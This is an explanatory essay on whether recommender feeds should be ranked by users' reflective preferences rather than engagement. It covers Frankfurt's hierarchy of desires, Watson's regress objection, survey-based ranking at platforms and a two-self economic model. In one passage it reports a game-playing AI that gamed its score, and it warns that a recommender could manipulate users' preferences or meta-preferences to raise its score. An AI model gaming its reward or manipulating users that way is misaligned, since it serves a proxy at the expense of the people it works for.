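# Objections to ranking recommendations by what users say they want to want

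## What ranking on reflective preferences means and why it is proposed

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, and in what order, from a collection too large to browse. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Netflix and Spotify all use one. Most large social platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, which is the estimated chance that a user will click, watch, like, comment on or share an item. Critics in philosophy, economics and psychology, and some engineers who build these systems, object that such a feed serves momentary preferences, which are what a person is inclined to choose while scrolling. They want it to serve reflective preferences, the ones a person endorses after thinking about them.

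Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe the usual defence of recommenders as the claim that the system estimates what users prefer, recommends accordingly, and so makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck think that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation. Advocates of reflective ranking mostly keep this defence's premise that satisfying preferences is good for people, and argue about which preferences should count.

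Suppose a nurse watches home-renovation clips on a video app after a late shift until she falls asleep. Whenever the app asks what she would like to see, she says long news reports. A feed based on her viewing would differ from one based on her answers, and somebody has to decide which one she gets.

### How a feed orders items

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) follows Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) in dividing a recommender's work into four stages. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation narrows the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores each of these. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to keep one creator from filling all the top places.

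The argument over reflective preferences is mostly about the score. It is a weighted sum, which Brown gives in this simplified form:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr stands for a predicted probability, and dwell time is how long the user stays on the item. The positive terms predict what the user will do, and the negative terms penalise content the platform wants less of. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper by platform staff and academics, that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments. But no term in the simplified version reflects what the user thinks of her own behaviour.

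The most practical reform adds one. The platform shows a small random sample of viewers an item-level survey, a question about one piece of content such as "would you like to see more like this?" It trains a model on the answers, predicts how every other user would answer about every other item, and gives that prediction a weight *w*:

New value = Value + *w* × Pr(favourable answer)

Some invented numbers for the nurse show how this works. Dwell time is in minutes, and neither item attracts a penalty.

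| | Renovation clip | Long news report |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(like) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pr(comment) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pr(share) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Expected dwell time | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value from engagement alone | 2.56 | 1.51 |
| Pr(favourable answer) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| New value if *w* = 1 | 2.86 | 2.31 |
| New value if *w* = 3 | 3.46 | 3.91 |

She gets the clip first when *w* is below 2.1 and the report first when it is above. That threshold is the gap in engagement value (1.05) divided by the gap in predicted answers (0.50). Ranking on reflective preferences is therefore a matter of degree. Her viewing and answers can't determine the right value of *w*, so someone at the platform picks it.

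The table also probably overstates the gap between the survey model's predictions for the two items. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate with actual answers at around 0.2. Predictions from a well-calibrated linear model with that correlation have only a fifth of the spread of the answers, so a realistic gap between two items might be 0.1 rather than 0.5. The survey prediction would then need a weight above 10.5 for the report to outrank the clip, which is more than the formula gives to a share.

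Platforms already do this in some form. Five of the seven represented at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said they were using item-level survey predictions. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta uses them on Facebook's short-video feed. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. It sorts the answers into two classes and trains a small model to predict them, using the main ranking model's existing predictions and some new features as inputs. The resulting probability enters the final value formula, where it gives a video a modest boost or a demotion. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules of thumb flagged as true interests, 48.3 percent were correct, compared with 63.2 percent for the survey model. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose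 by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

The company's own figures are encouraging, but they don't show whether the recommendations served users' interests. The nurse could truthfully give a renovation clip five out of five and still wish she had watched something else. And because engagement rose together with the ratings, we can learn little from the test about the disputed cases, where ratings and engagement conflict.

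### Five things called a reflective preference

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied much of the vocabulary in 1971, when he argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt also used a narrower term, second-order volition, for wanting a particular desire to be the one that actually moves you. To show that someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition, he imagined a therapist who would like to feel an addict's craving, in order to understand his patients, but has no wish to act on it.

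Critics of feeds are usually concerned with second-order volitions, which are wants about which desires to act on. The nurse may be content to enjoy renovation clips and only want to keep that taste from determining how she spends her evenings. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, meaning that it does not care which of its desires it acts on. A system that uses only watch histories cannot distinguish the nurse from a wanton who watched the same clips.

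Writers on recommenders use "reflective preference" more loosely, for at least five things. One is Frankfurt's second-order desire, such as the nurse's wish that she were less drawn to the clips. Another is a stated preference, which is what she says she wants when asked. Stated preferences are easy to collect by survey and easy to confuse with second-order desires, but she may ask for more news just because she likes it, without judging her desires.

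Finding a user's ideal preference takes two questions, one about how much she actually wants to watch a report and one about how much she would ideally want to. The gap between her answers is about as close as a questionnaire gets to measuring a second-order desire, and researchers have built experimental recommenders that use it.

Another kind of reflective preference is a plan made in advance, as when the nurse saves three documentaries on Sunday afternoon for the week. Plans have some of the strongest evidence behind them, because people sometimes give something up to keep them. Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Seventy-eight percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, even without an incentive, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day,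 or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. The economists concluded that people use more digital media than they would have chosen beforehand.

The last kind is the judgment in hindsight, which is what the nurse thinks of her evening once it is over. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, appealed to this kind of judgment in 2018. He wrote that as content gets closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with it more "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content," a remark that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

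These can all differ for a single evening. The nurse may have planned to watch documentaries but said in the survey that she wanted news. She may also have no wish to lose her taste for renovation, and may go to bed thinking the clips were just what she needed. A platform that promised to serve her reflective preferences would still have to say which of these it meant.

Some writers aim at preferences that no single question measures. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Nobody can observe these directly, so the five measures are at best evidence of them, and each objection to reflective ranking weakens some of that evidence more than the rest. For example, a wish to look good can lead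 the nurse to exaggerate in a survey, but it explains less about why someone keeps a binding limit on her phone for weeks. Difficulty predicting her own moods makes the nurse's Sunday plan less reliable but largely doesn't affect her verdict at bedtime, because by then she has seen the clips.

### Why critics distrust the click

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) write in *Human bias in algorithm design* that designers train these systems by treating behaviour as a guide both to what users rationally prefer and to what will improve their lives. Economists call the preferences people show by what they choose or do "revealed preferences". Morewedge and colleagues argue that decades of research on decision-making have found systematic ways for both inferences to fail.

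Inferring preferences from behavior can fail partly because behavior also depends on habit and context. Most smokers want to quit, but a model that learned from their purchases would infer that they want cigarettes. Workers save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises than when it comes out of current pay. A model would infer that they prefer to save a lot if it observed only the first arrangement, and little if it observed only the second, even if their values were the same in both.

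A feed also records only what people choose in the moment, when immediate rewards weigh most. It misses what they wanted beforehand and what they thought later. Morewedge and colleagues describe this as a conflict between "wants" and "shoulds". Netflix users, for example, fill their watch lists with highbrow films but end up streaming lowbrow ones. The selection of items shown distorts the record too. People can only click on what they see, and recommenders favour items that are already popular because they need many observations to predict well.

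In one supporting experiment, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being and used the site 22 percent less afterwards, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. This result concerns how much people use a feed, and does not show that they wanted different items in it. Morewedge and colleagues cite an audit that is more relevant. It found that a Facebook algorithm trained on what people consumed in the newsfeed, which is fairly intuitive behaviour, was more biased against out-groups than one trained on their choice of friends, which is more deliberate.

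A platform that relies on users' momentary behaviour can misjudge even its own interests. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. YouTube used a quality label rather than a survey, so the result does not show that ranking on stated preferences works, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that what people watch this week is what they will keep coming back for.

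Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, explain why platforms would tolerate the mismatch. Engagement brings users back, exposes them to advertising and yields data that the company can sell. In their central example, clickbait, a person may be unable to resist a headline about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now. She may also have a higher-order preference not to be drawn to such headlines, because she cares about getting work done, following accurate news and spending less time on screens, but her clicks don't record that preference. On this view, clicks, likes, ratings and viewing times are rough proxies for what people care about, and a system that maximises a proxy may end up failing to serve what people care about. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle and crash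 into objects that scored, and it outscored most human players without ever finishing the race. A recommender could similarly shift its users' preferences toward whatever is easiest to predict and satisfy.

Schuster and Lazar's argument supports reflective ranking only in part. They hold that people have moral duties about what they attend to, and that a depressed friend's posts about her divorce matter more than celebrity gossip, whatever the user prefers. They also doubt that showing people the right things is enough. Someone who notices her friend only because an algorithm showed her the post is not attending for her own moral reasons, and that objection applies to reflective feeds as much as to current ones.

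Brown argues, without assuming that users are weak-willed, that viewing time does not show what they want. He imagines scrolling past one video and stopping on the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more. It may have caught his eye, though he has no view on whether he should see others like it. He may think it a waste of time and prefer the first video, or a different kind altogether. He may have hated it throughout, or not been watching at all because his spouse had started talking to him. The log shows twelve seconds in every case. Brown takes the general point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observed choices do not reveal what lies behind them. To an observer, a smoker enjoying a well-earned reward looks much like one ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown concludes that a recommender that depends on such signals sets people against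 their own second-order desires by design.

Brown's conclusion is a little too quick. Platforms combine many signals, and some of them, such as following a creator or bookmarking a video, take effort and intent. Those would separate several of Brown's six cases. Platforms also collect signals over many sessions, and an interruption by a spouse would not recur in every one. But no amount of watch time can distinguish a viewer who is content to have her eye caught from one who minds, and the nurse's case depends on that distinction. Brown seems right that someone eventually has to ask her whether she endorses what she does.

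Few advocates want recommenders to ignore users' behaviour entirely. Morewedge and colleagues reject fully replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people often know what they like without knowing why, and recommend models that combine the two. Brown favours surveys and other controls but sees a drawback in too much control. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. A feed that relied on her instructions would probably never have shown them to her.

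In an example similar to the nurse's, Morewedge and colleagues write that users may value learning about the economy and the climate yet feel that entertainment and sports news is all they can handle after work. They offer this as a reason to distrust behaviour, but it could equally describe a tired person making a sensible decision about how to spend the last hour of her day. Much of the case for ranking on reflective preferences depends on which description is right.

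### Four objections

A second-order desire is still a desire, and it is unclear why it should have authority over the desire a person disapproves of. People tend to give survey answers that sound good, either to make an impression or because they sincerely hope to become someone who would mean them. People who are rested and calm also misjudge what they will want when they are tired or upset, so what a nurse says at lunchtime may be a poor guide to what she will want at midnight. Whoever designs the ranking has to decide what counts as her better self, and may serve an idealized version of her and neglect the life she actually leads.

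## Why higher-order desires may lack special authority

Suppose a nurse wants to watch renovation clips after a late shift but wishes she didn't want to. Advocates of reflective ranking would usually have the app act on that wish, because she reached it by thinking. But suppose she has thought a little further and also wishes she were less severe about her evenings. Her first wish favours a feed without the clips, and her second favours a feed that includes them.

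Philosophers debating free will in the 1970s worked through this difficulty. Frankfurt had proposed that a desire is truly a person's own when she wants it to be the one that moves her. Brown's case against engagement-based ranking relies on this proposal. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) raised an objection that the proposal's defenders have been trying to answer ever since.

### The regress

Under one rule, a desire counts as the nurse's own only if she has a higher-order desire that endorses it. Her desire for the clips fails this test because she disapproves of it, so her disapproval seems to represent her better. But the disapproval is also a desire, and it fails the same test because she wishes she were less severe. That wish also needs an endorsement, which it lacks if she suspects that she lets herself off too easily.

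| Level | What the nurse wants | What a feed that stopped here would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To watch renovation clips | Clips |
| 2 | Not to be moved by her desire for clips | Fewer clips |
| 3 | To be less severe about her evenings | Clips |
| 4 | Not to excuse herself so easily | Fewer clips |

A platform that followed the rule would reverse its recommendations at every level and would have no reason to stop at any of them.

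Frankfurt wrote in his 1971 essay that only "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" keep a person from extending the series of higher-order desires forever. This regress combines three problems. The most serious one doesn't depend on the number of levels, so the regress is more than a logical worry even though few people get past the third level in practice.

If every endorsement needs another, the series never ends, so no desire ever qualifies and nothing the nurse wants is her own. A defender can escape this by exempting some level from the rule, but without a reason for exempting that level, the stopping point is arbitrary. Fatigue may explain why the nurse stopped reflecting at level three on a particular night, but that is no reason to think level three represents her better than level two.

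The authority problem remains even if the series is short. If the nurse wants the clips, disapproves of wanting them, and never thinks about it again, her series ends after two levels. That leaves Watson's question of why she should care about the second level. A person could be as indifferent about which of her second-order desires prevails as Frankfurt's wanton is about its first-order ones. Watson argued that second-order desires are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders."

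Frankfurt partly concedes this in his essay. He noted that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake, and that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. He was also trying to explain what it is to have a free will, not what is good for someone. Even if he was right that a desire the nurse endorses is more her own, we would need a further argument to show that she is better off when an app serves it.

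The weight *w* that a platform gives to predicted survey answers in effect sets how much authority those answers have. A large *w* treats the nurse's reflective answers as more important than her viewing, and their being reflective does not by itself justify that. Letting her choose *w* would probably be more respectful than choosing it for her, but her choice would be a judgment about how much her reflective answers should count, and we could ask how much authority that judgment should have.

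Watson's argument removes the automatic priority of higher-order desires, but it doesn't give priority to lower-order ones, so it doesn't support ranking by clicks. A platform that ranks by watch time has also chosen a level of desire to stop at, and it needs a reason for that choice.

### Whether a decision can end the series

Frankfurt's first reply was that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by making a decisive commitment. His example is someone who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If we ask whether he wants to want this, he can properly answer that the question does not arise. Frankfurt says the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson objected that if a decisive commitment just means refusing to consider further levels, the stopping point is still arbitrary.

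Frankfurt returned to the problem in 1987. Christman's survey of work on autonomy, *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), quotes Frankfurt's revised definition, under which a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. Frankfurt compared this to checking a sum (discussed in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Frankfurt II*). Someone who adds up a column of figures checks the total until she is confident that another check would agree. Stopping there is not arbitrary, even though she may be wrong.

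The comparison shows that stopping can be reasonable. But a sum has a correct total that further checking can find, and it is less clear what further inquiry into the nurse's disapproval would find. She might learn more about what she wants, in which case the series resumes. Or she might learn whether the clips really are a poor way to spend an evening. In that case, any authority comes from her reasons for thinking so, and the level of the desire no longer matters. Christman points out that Frankfurt may have meant that the commitment must be objectively reasonable, which would make rationality a condition of autonomy.

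In later work Frankfurt required less. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes the condition as satisfaction, meaning that the person has no still higher-order aversion to the desire. This ends the series, because the absence of an objection is not another desire that needs endorsing. The nurse's disapproval of the clips fails the condition because she has an aversion to her own severity, but it would have passed if she had never thought about her severity. People can lack an objection because they have resigned themselves or because nobody ever asked, and it is hard to see how that gives a desire authority.

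Some critics reject the ideal of a wholehearted, undivided will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* article cites Edwina Barvosa-Carter, who sees ambivalence as unavoidable for many people, especially those of mixed race who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. The nurse's division is less serious, but she too may have good reasons on both sides. If a survey required a firm answer from her, the platform would treat her view as more settled than it is.

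A platform could observe little of what these accounts require. It could ask the nurse to confirm a choice, but it could not see whether she had reservations. A binding commitment, such as a viewing limit she can't easily override, would be better evidence. Satisfaction is even harder to observe because its only outward sign is that she doesn't complain or change her settings, which might also mean that she has given up or never found the menu.

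### Values and policies

Watson's own solution relied on a different source of motivation rather than a higher level of desire. He distinguished desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it good or worth doing. In one example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in it. In milder and more common cases, a person values both options but more strongly desires the one she values less. Watson took people's values to be the principles and ends that they would say define a good and defensible life if they were calm and not deceiving themselves.

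On this view, people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and their wishes about which desires should move them follow from the answer. If that is right, a platform would learn more by asking the nurse whether a video was worth her time than by asking whether she wants to want such videos. The first question also avoids the regress, because her reasons for thinking a video worthwhile are about the video rather than about her desires.

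Appealing to what the nurse values does not automatically favour the news, however. Watson observed that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them, as when we eat for pleasure, and that these may be among the most worthwhile parts of a life. The nurse may value the clips in this way, caring about them a good deal after a shift but not at noon. Watson also contrasted a celibate who thinks he is giving up something good with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in suppressing them. A platform could draw the same distinction by asking the nurse whether she would miss the clips. If she would, her request for more news is a trade-off between two things she values, and removing the clips altogether would go against it.

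Watson admitted that it is hard to distinguish valuing from wanting by behaviour, but he held that values must considerably influence what people do. If someone is never inclined to act on an alleged value, even in suitable circumstances, that is evidence that she doesn't hold it. The viewing log can therefore legitimately be used to assess what a user says she values. If the nurse has ignored every long report for a year, including on her days off, her stated regard for news is doubtful. If she watches them on days off and avoids them only after late shifts, we have some reason to believe her, and also to think that she wants them when she hasn't just worked a late shift.

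The appeal to values has its own weaknesses. Watson called it "something of a fiction" that most people have an articulate conception of the good, so a platform that asked users for one might get answers they had just made up. He also conceded later, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, that someone may freely do what she finds fun without valuing it as the best thing to do. The nurse might watch her clips in that spirit, and her considered ranking of activities would then leave out something she stands behind.

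The philosopher Michael Bratman looks for authority in policies, which are general intentions about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. The nurse might have a policy of giving no weight to her desire to watch the clips on work nights. Bratman thinks such a policy can represent her because it helps organise her life over time, so it doesn't need a higher desire to approve it.

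Of these accounts, Bratman's would give a recommender the most to observe. A user who sets a limit and keeps it for weeks, as most participants did in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's phone experiment, provides evidence that a single survey answer can't. But a policy and a habit can look the same in a log. The nurse may watch clips after every late shift because she decided long ago that those hours were for rest, or because she has never decided anything. Policies can also outlast the reasons for them. Someone who resolved to follow the news closely during an election may still be doing so dutifully three years later. Her policy is hers because it organises her evenings, but she might still be better off dropping it.

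### Where reflective desires come from

The accounts so far are mostly about how the nurse's attitudes fit together, not how she acquired them. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls such theories, including Frankfurt's and Bratman's, structural and contrasts them with procedural theories such as Gerald Dworkin's and Christman's. The contrast matters because of the origin problem, which Thalberg discussed in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978). He asked whether acting on a desire that came from childhood conditioning, hypnosis or brainwashing makes a person less autonomous, and what distinguishes such a desire from an ordinary one.

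Higher-order desires can be products of conditioning too. Christman describes a woman whose upbringing taught her to see being a subservient housewife as her calling. She wants that life and approves of wanting it, so a hierarchical theory has to count her as autonomous. In his introduction to the 1982 anthology, Watson made a similar point about the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to love their place in it. Their second-order volitions might work perfectly. Watson added in a footnote that the objection applied equally to his own theory. It also applies to decisive commitments. Christman notes that a hypnotist could implant a desire along with an instruction to keep identifying with it, even after the person learns about the hypnosis.

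The nurse's history is less dramatic, but it raises the same doubt. Perhaps her parents thought that anyone who watched television before midnight was lazy. Watson called attitudes acquired this way acculturated. His example is a person who still recoils from divorce but sees no justification for staying married. Such attitudes produce guilt, and people express them in the language of values, but Watson did not count them as values unless the person also judges that they are right. If the nurse says in a survey that the clips are a waste of time, she could be stating her own judgment or repeating an attitude she was raised with, and her answer would be the same either way.

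Advertising and the feed itself may also have shaped what a user says she wants to want. Someone who watches many videos about productive routines may come to disapprove of her own leisure. Asking people about their preferences can shape them too. Brown accepts that people form some preferences only when asked about them, and imagines an unhappy lawyer who comes to want a painter's life only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. A survey about ideal viewing could likewise help create the preference the platform means to measure.

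Marilyn Friedman used the origin problem to question why the true self should be identified with a person's highest-order desires. In her example, as Christman reports it, a woman hates doing the dishes but forces herself to do them out of regard for a role that others have conditioned her to accept. Her reluctance seems to reflect who she is better than her principles do. Friedman proposed that people integrate their desires of different orders without giving any desire authority because of its rank. A recommender built on this view would leave the nurse to resolve a conflict between her viewing and her survey answers, and would not assume that the answers were right.

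Procedural theories try to address directly where desires come from. Dworkin required that a person identify with her desires under procedural independence, meaning free of influences that subvert her critical faculties. Thalberg objected that this brings back the regress, since the act of identifying must itself be independent, which requires another act at a higher level. If the series instead ends in something the person never endorsed, her autonomy seems to begin with something over which she had no autonomy. Christman calls this the *ab initio* problem.

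Frankfurt answered that a desire's origins do not matter as long as the person identifies with it. That is hard to accept in the hypnosis case, but it is more plausible in ordinary life. Everyone's values come from somewhere, and we don't normally dismiss a nurse's compassion because she learned it from her mother. We could reasonably ask whether the user would keep her disapproval of the clips once she understood where it came from. Disapproval produced by clever hypnosis could survive this test, but much of the disapproval produced by ordinary social pressure probably would not.

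The origin problem also applies at least as strongly to the preferences that clicks express. The nurse could only acquire a taste for videos the app chose to show her. The problem does mean that when a platform's own recommendations produced a user's answer, the answer is not independent evidence of what the user wants. A platform could check whether its recommendations influence answers by giving randomly chosen groups of users different feeds for several months and comparing what they then say they would ideally watch.

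### When the unreflective self knows better

In some cases the higher desire clearly deserves to lose. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly's best-known example comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing, as his society has taught him, that he ought to turn Jim in. When he has the chance, he finds that he can't, and he condemns himself as weak. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because he has come to respond to Jim as a fellow human being through their time together, even though his considered opinions have not changed.

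An adviser that served Huck's reflective preferences would have helped him betray his friend. The example is powerful because we know on independent grounds that slavery is wrong and that Huck's conscience is mistaken. A platform usually has no comparable knowledge. It can detect that the nurse's viewing conflicts with her answers, but it would need its own opinion about how she ought to live to decide that her viewing is the wiser of the two. Arpaly's argument therefore shows that reflection can be wrong, but it doesn't give a recommender any way to tell when.

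The economist Tyler Cowen made a related case in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* (1991). He observed that writers on self-control usually describe a far-sighted self trying to restrain an impulsive one. Cowen argued that people also try to free their spontaneous side from an overly rule-bound one, and that neither side has a general claim to be the real person. If the nurse mutes her news alerts after a shift, she may be managing herself as deliberately as someone who sets a screen-time limit. A platform that counted only restrictions as evidence of her reflective preferences would miss this kind of self-management.

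Brown's example of Ellie House, the journalist whose recommendations led her to recognise that she was bisexual, is closer to how an actual recommender works. Brown thinks authenticity includes both acting on the desires one endorses and understanding what those desires are or could be. These can conflict. More control would have given House a feed that matched her view of herself at the time, and might have kept her from revising that view.

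Casey Doyle, another philosopher, objects that people who defer to an algorithm's inferences about them stop making up their own minds. Brown replies that House did not defer, since the recommendations prompted a question that she answered herself. I see no fault in that reply as far as it goes, but it also limits what we can conclude from the case.

House's viewing may have revealed something about her that she hadn't recognized, but she determined what it meant by reflecting on it later. Her story supports showing people some things they did not ask for, but not putting clicks ahead of what people conclude after thinking about them.

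Recommendations can also mislead the people who learn from them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she behaves like a conservative, so she limits contact with her relatives. But the content may have appeared only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Brown's remedy is for surveys to tell users how the system has grouped them before asking whether they want more of the same. House would still have had her moment of recognition, and Farah would have known that the cause was her address. But the remedy depends on accurate explanations, and Brown acknowledges that engineers can't yet provide them for the most sophisticated recommenders.

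### Proposals to learn preferences about preferences

Some researchers want recommenders to learn higher-order preferences directly. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) addresses the worry that a system can improve its predictions by changing its users' tastes. Earlier proposals tried to remove the incentive to do so, or to penalise changes that a random selection of items would not have caused. Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some changes. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. They argue that a system has to know users' meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, to separate welcome changes from manipulation.

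They sort these into four kinds. A person may like something and be glad of it, or like it and wish she didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure. She may dislike something and approve of disliking it, or dislike it and regret that, as many people do with exercise. They also distinguish wishes about one's present tastes from wishes about one's future ones, since someone can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. If the nurse wants her taste for renovation to fade, a platform has some reason to show her fewer clips, but that reason is much weaker if she only feels a little guilty about it.

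Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could tell users what it has inferred about them, for instance that they like 1970s musicals, and ask whether this is right. The answer would be useful, but it might not be a meta-preference. Christman notes that identifying with a desire can mean either acknowledging that one has it or approving of it. The nurse could confirm that she likes renovation clips while wishing she didn't, so the system would need to ask both whether she likes them and whether she approves of liking them.

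The regress also arises in Ashton and Franklin's design, which allows meta-preferences of any level but doesn't specify which level should prevail when two of them conflict. They say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Stability is a practical advantage, since a platform can't act on an attitude that changes every hour, but prejudices and inherited guilt can be stable too.

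They also admit that a recommender might change the meta-preferences themselves and so make its influence look legitimate. *It's Easy Being Free* suggests why this is a real danger. A person whose desires conflict can revise her second-order volitions to fit her first-order ones, and this may sometimes be the more rational course. Suppose a platform rewarded its system when users watched what they said they approved of. The system could raise its score by showing the nurse more news, or by showing her videos that persuaded her to stop worrying about the clips. The videos would raise the score whether or not she was right to stop worrying.

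### What reflection can still contribute

The regress defeats the claim that a higher desire should prevail just because it is higher, but there are other reasons to consult people's reflection. When the nurse reflects, she can consider her sleep, her work and the rest of her week, which a twelve-second view doesn't record. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Frankfurt and Dworkin wanted to identify the decisions that deserve protection from paternalistic interference, and a decision that fits someone's wider commitments has a good claim to that protection. The nurse's reflective answers are also one of the few ways she can correct a system that otherwise learns from her reactions.

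How much weight an answer deserves then depends on the reasons for it. If the nurse says that the clips keep her up until two and leave her exhausted on the ward, her reason would count at any level of the table. If she can say only that a serious person would be watching the news, the platform has much less reason to change her feed.

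## Economic models that count only the reflective self

An economist has to define what it means for a feed to serve its users before measuring how well it does so. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, define it by what the reflective self wants. Their model gives a precise reason to distrust engagement, and it can also be used to calculate how much of the case against engagement depends on that definition.

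Kleinberg and colleagues begin with a guest at a party who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would be much safer. They argue that a platform that learns from engagement is in the host's position, even if it cares only about its users' happiness and not about advertising.

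### How the two-self model works

In the model, a user sees items one at a time, and two systems decide what she does. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, she automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2, which is reflective and looks ahead, decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app at all, taking into account that system 1 may keep her there longer than system 2 would choose.

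Four quantities determine what happens:

- *p*, or moreishness, is the chance that an item appeals to system 1.
- *q*, or span, is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- *W* is what she could have gained by spending the same time on something else.

A session has two phases. System 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each of them gains her *v̄* − *W*. After that she gets nothing more from the items but still loses *W* on each one, and she can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Her expected utility E[*S*] and expected session length E[*T*] are therefore:

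E[*S*] = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the first expression is negative, system 2 keeps her off the app and both quantities are zero.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v̄* is 2 and *q* is 0.8 for the nurse with the renovation clips, so she wants five clips on an average night. The table shows what happens as the platform finds clips that are harder to stop watching but no better.

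| *p* | Clips she wants | Clips she watches, E[*T*] | Her utility, E[*S*] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 0 (a session would cost her 4) |

A platform that monitored session length would see the user's sessions double in length before she left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, session length peaks exactly where the user's utility has fallen to zero. They suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

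Longer sessions can also be good for her. If *p* were 0 and *q* were 0.875, the nurse would want eight clips, watch eight and gain 8. With *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.8, she also watches eight but gains only 2. The average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to distinguish a feed that satisfies her from one she struggles to leave.

Engagement can mislead even when system 1 has no influence. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If *p* is 0, *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and *v̄* falls from 2 to 1.3, the viewer watches ten videos instead of five, but her utility drops from 5 to 3. She has no inner conflict, so this objection to engagement doesn't depend on any view about which self deserves priority.

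Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, the feed that maximises engagement is close to the best one for the user. Their case against clicks therefore depends on what content the platform shows.

### Counting the impulsive self's enjoyment

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as her "actual" preferences and system 1's as an obstacle to satisfying them. System 1's enjoyment affects how long she stays, but it is not counted in E[*S*]. A clip she finds hilarious and one that barely holds her attention count the same if system 2 would rather stop watching.

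An invented extension of the model shows how much this choice matters. In it, each clip that appeals to system 1 gives the nurse one unit of enjoyment, as much as she gives up by watching it. A share *p* of the clips appeals to system 1, so her expected enjoyment is *p* × E[*T*]. Her welfare is then E[*S*] plus this enjoyment times a weight between 0 and 1.

| *p* | E[*S*], which is welfare at weight 0 | Enjoyment | Welfare at weight 0.5 | Welfare at weight 1 |
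|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

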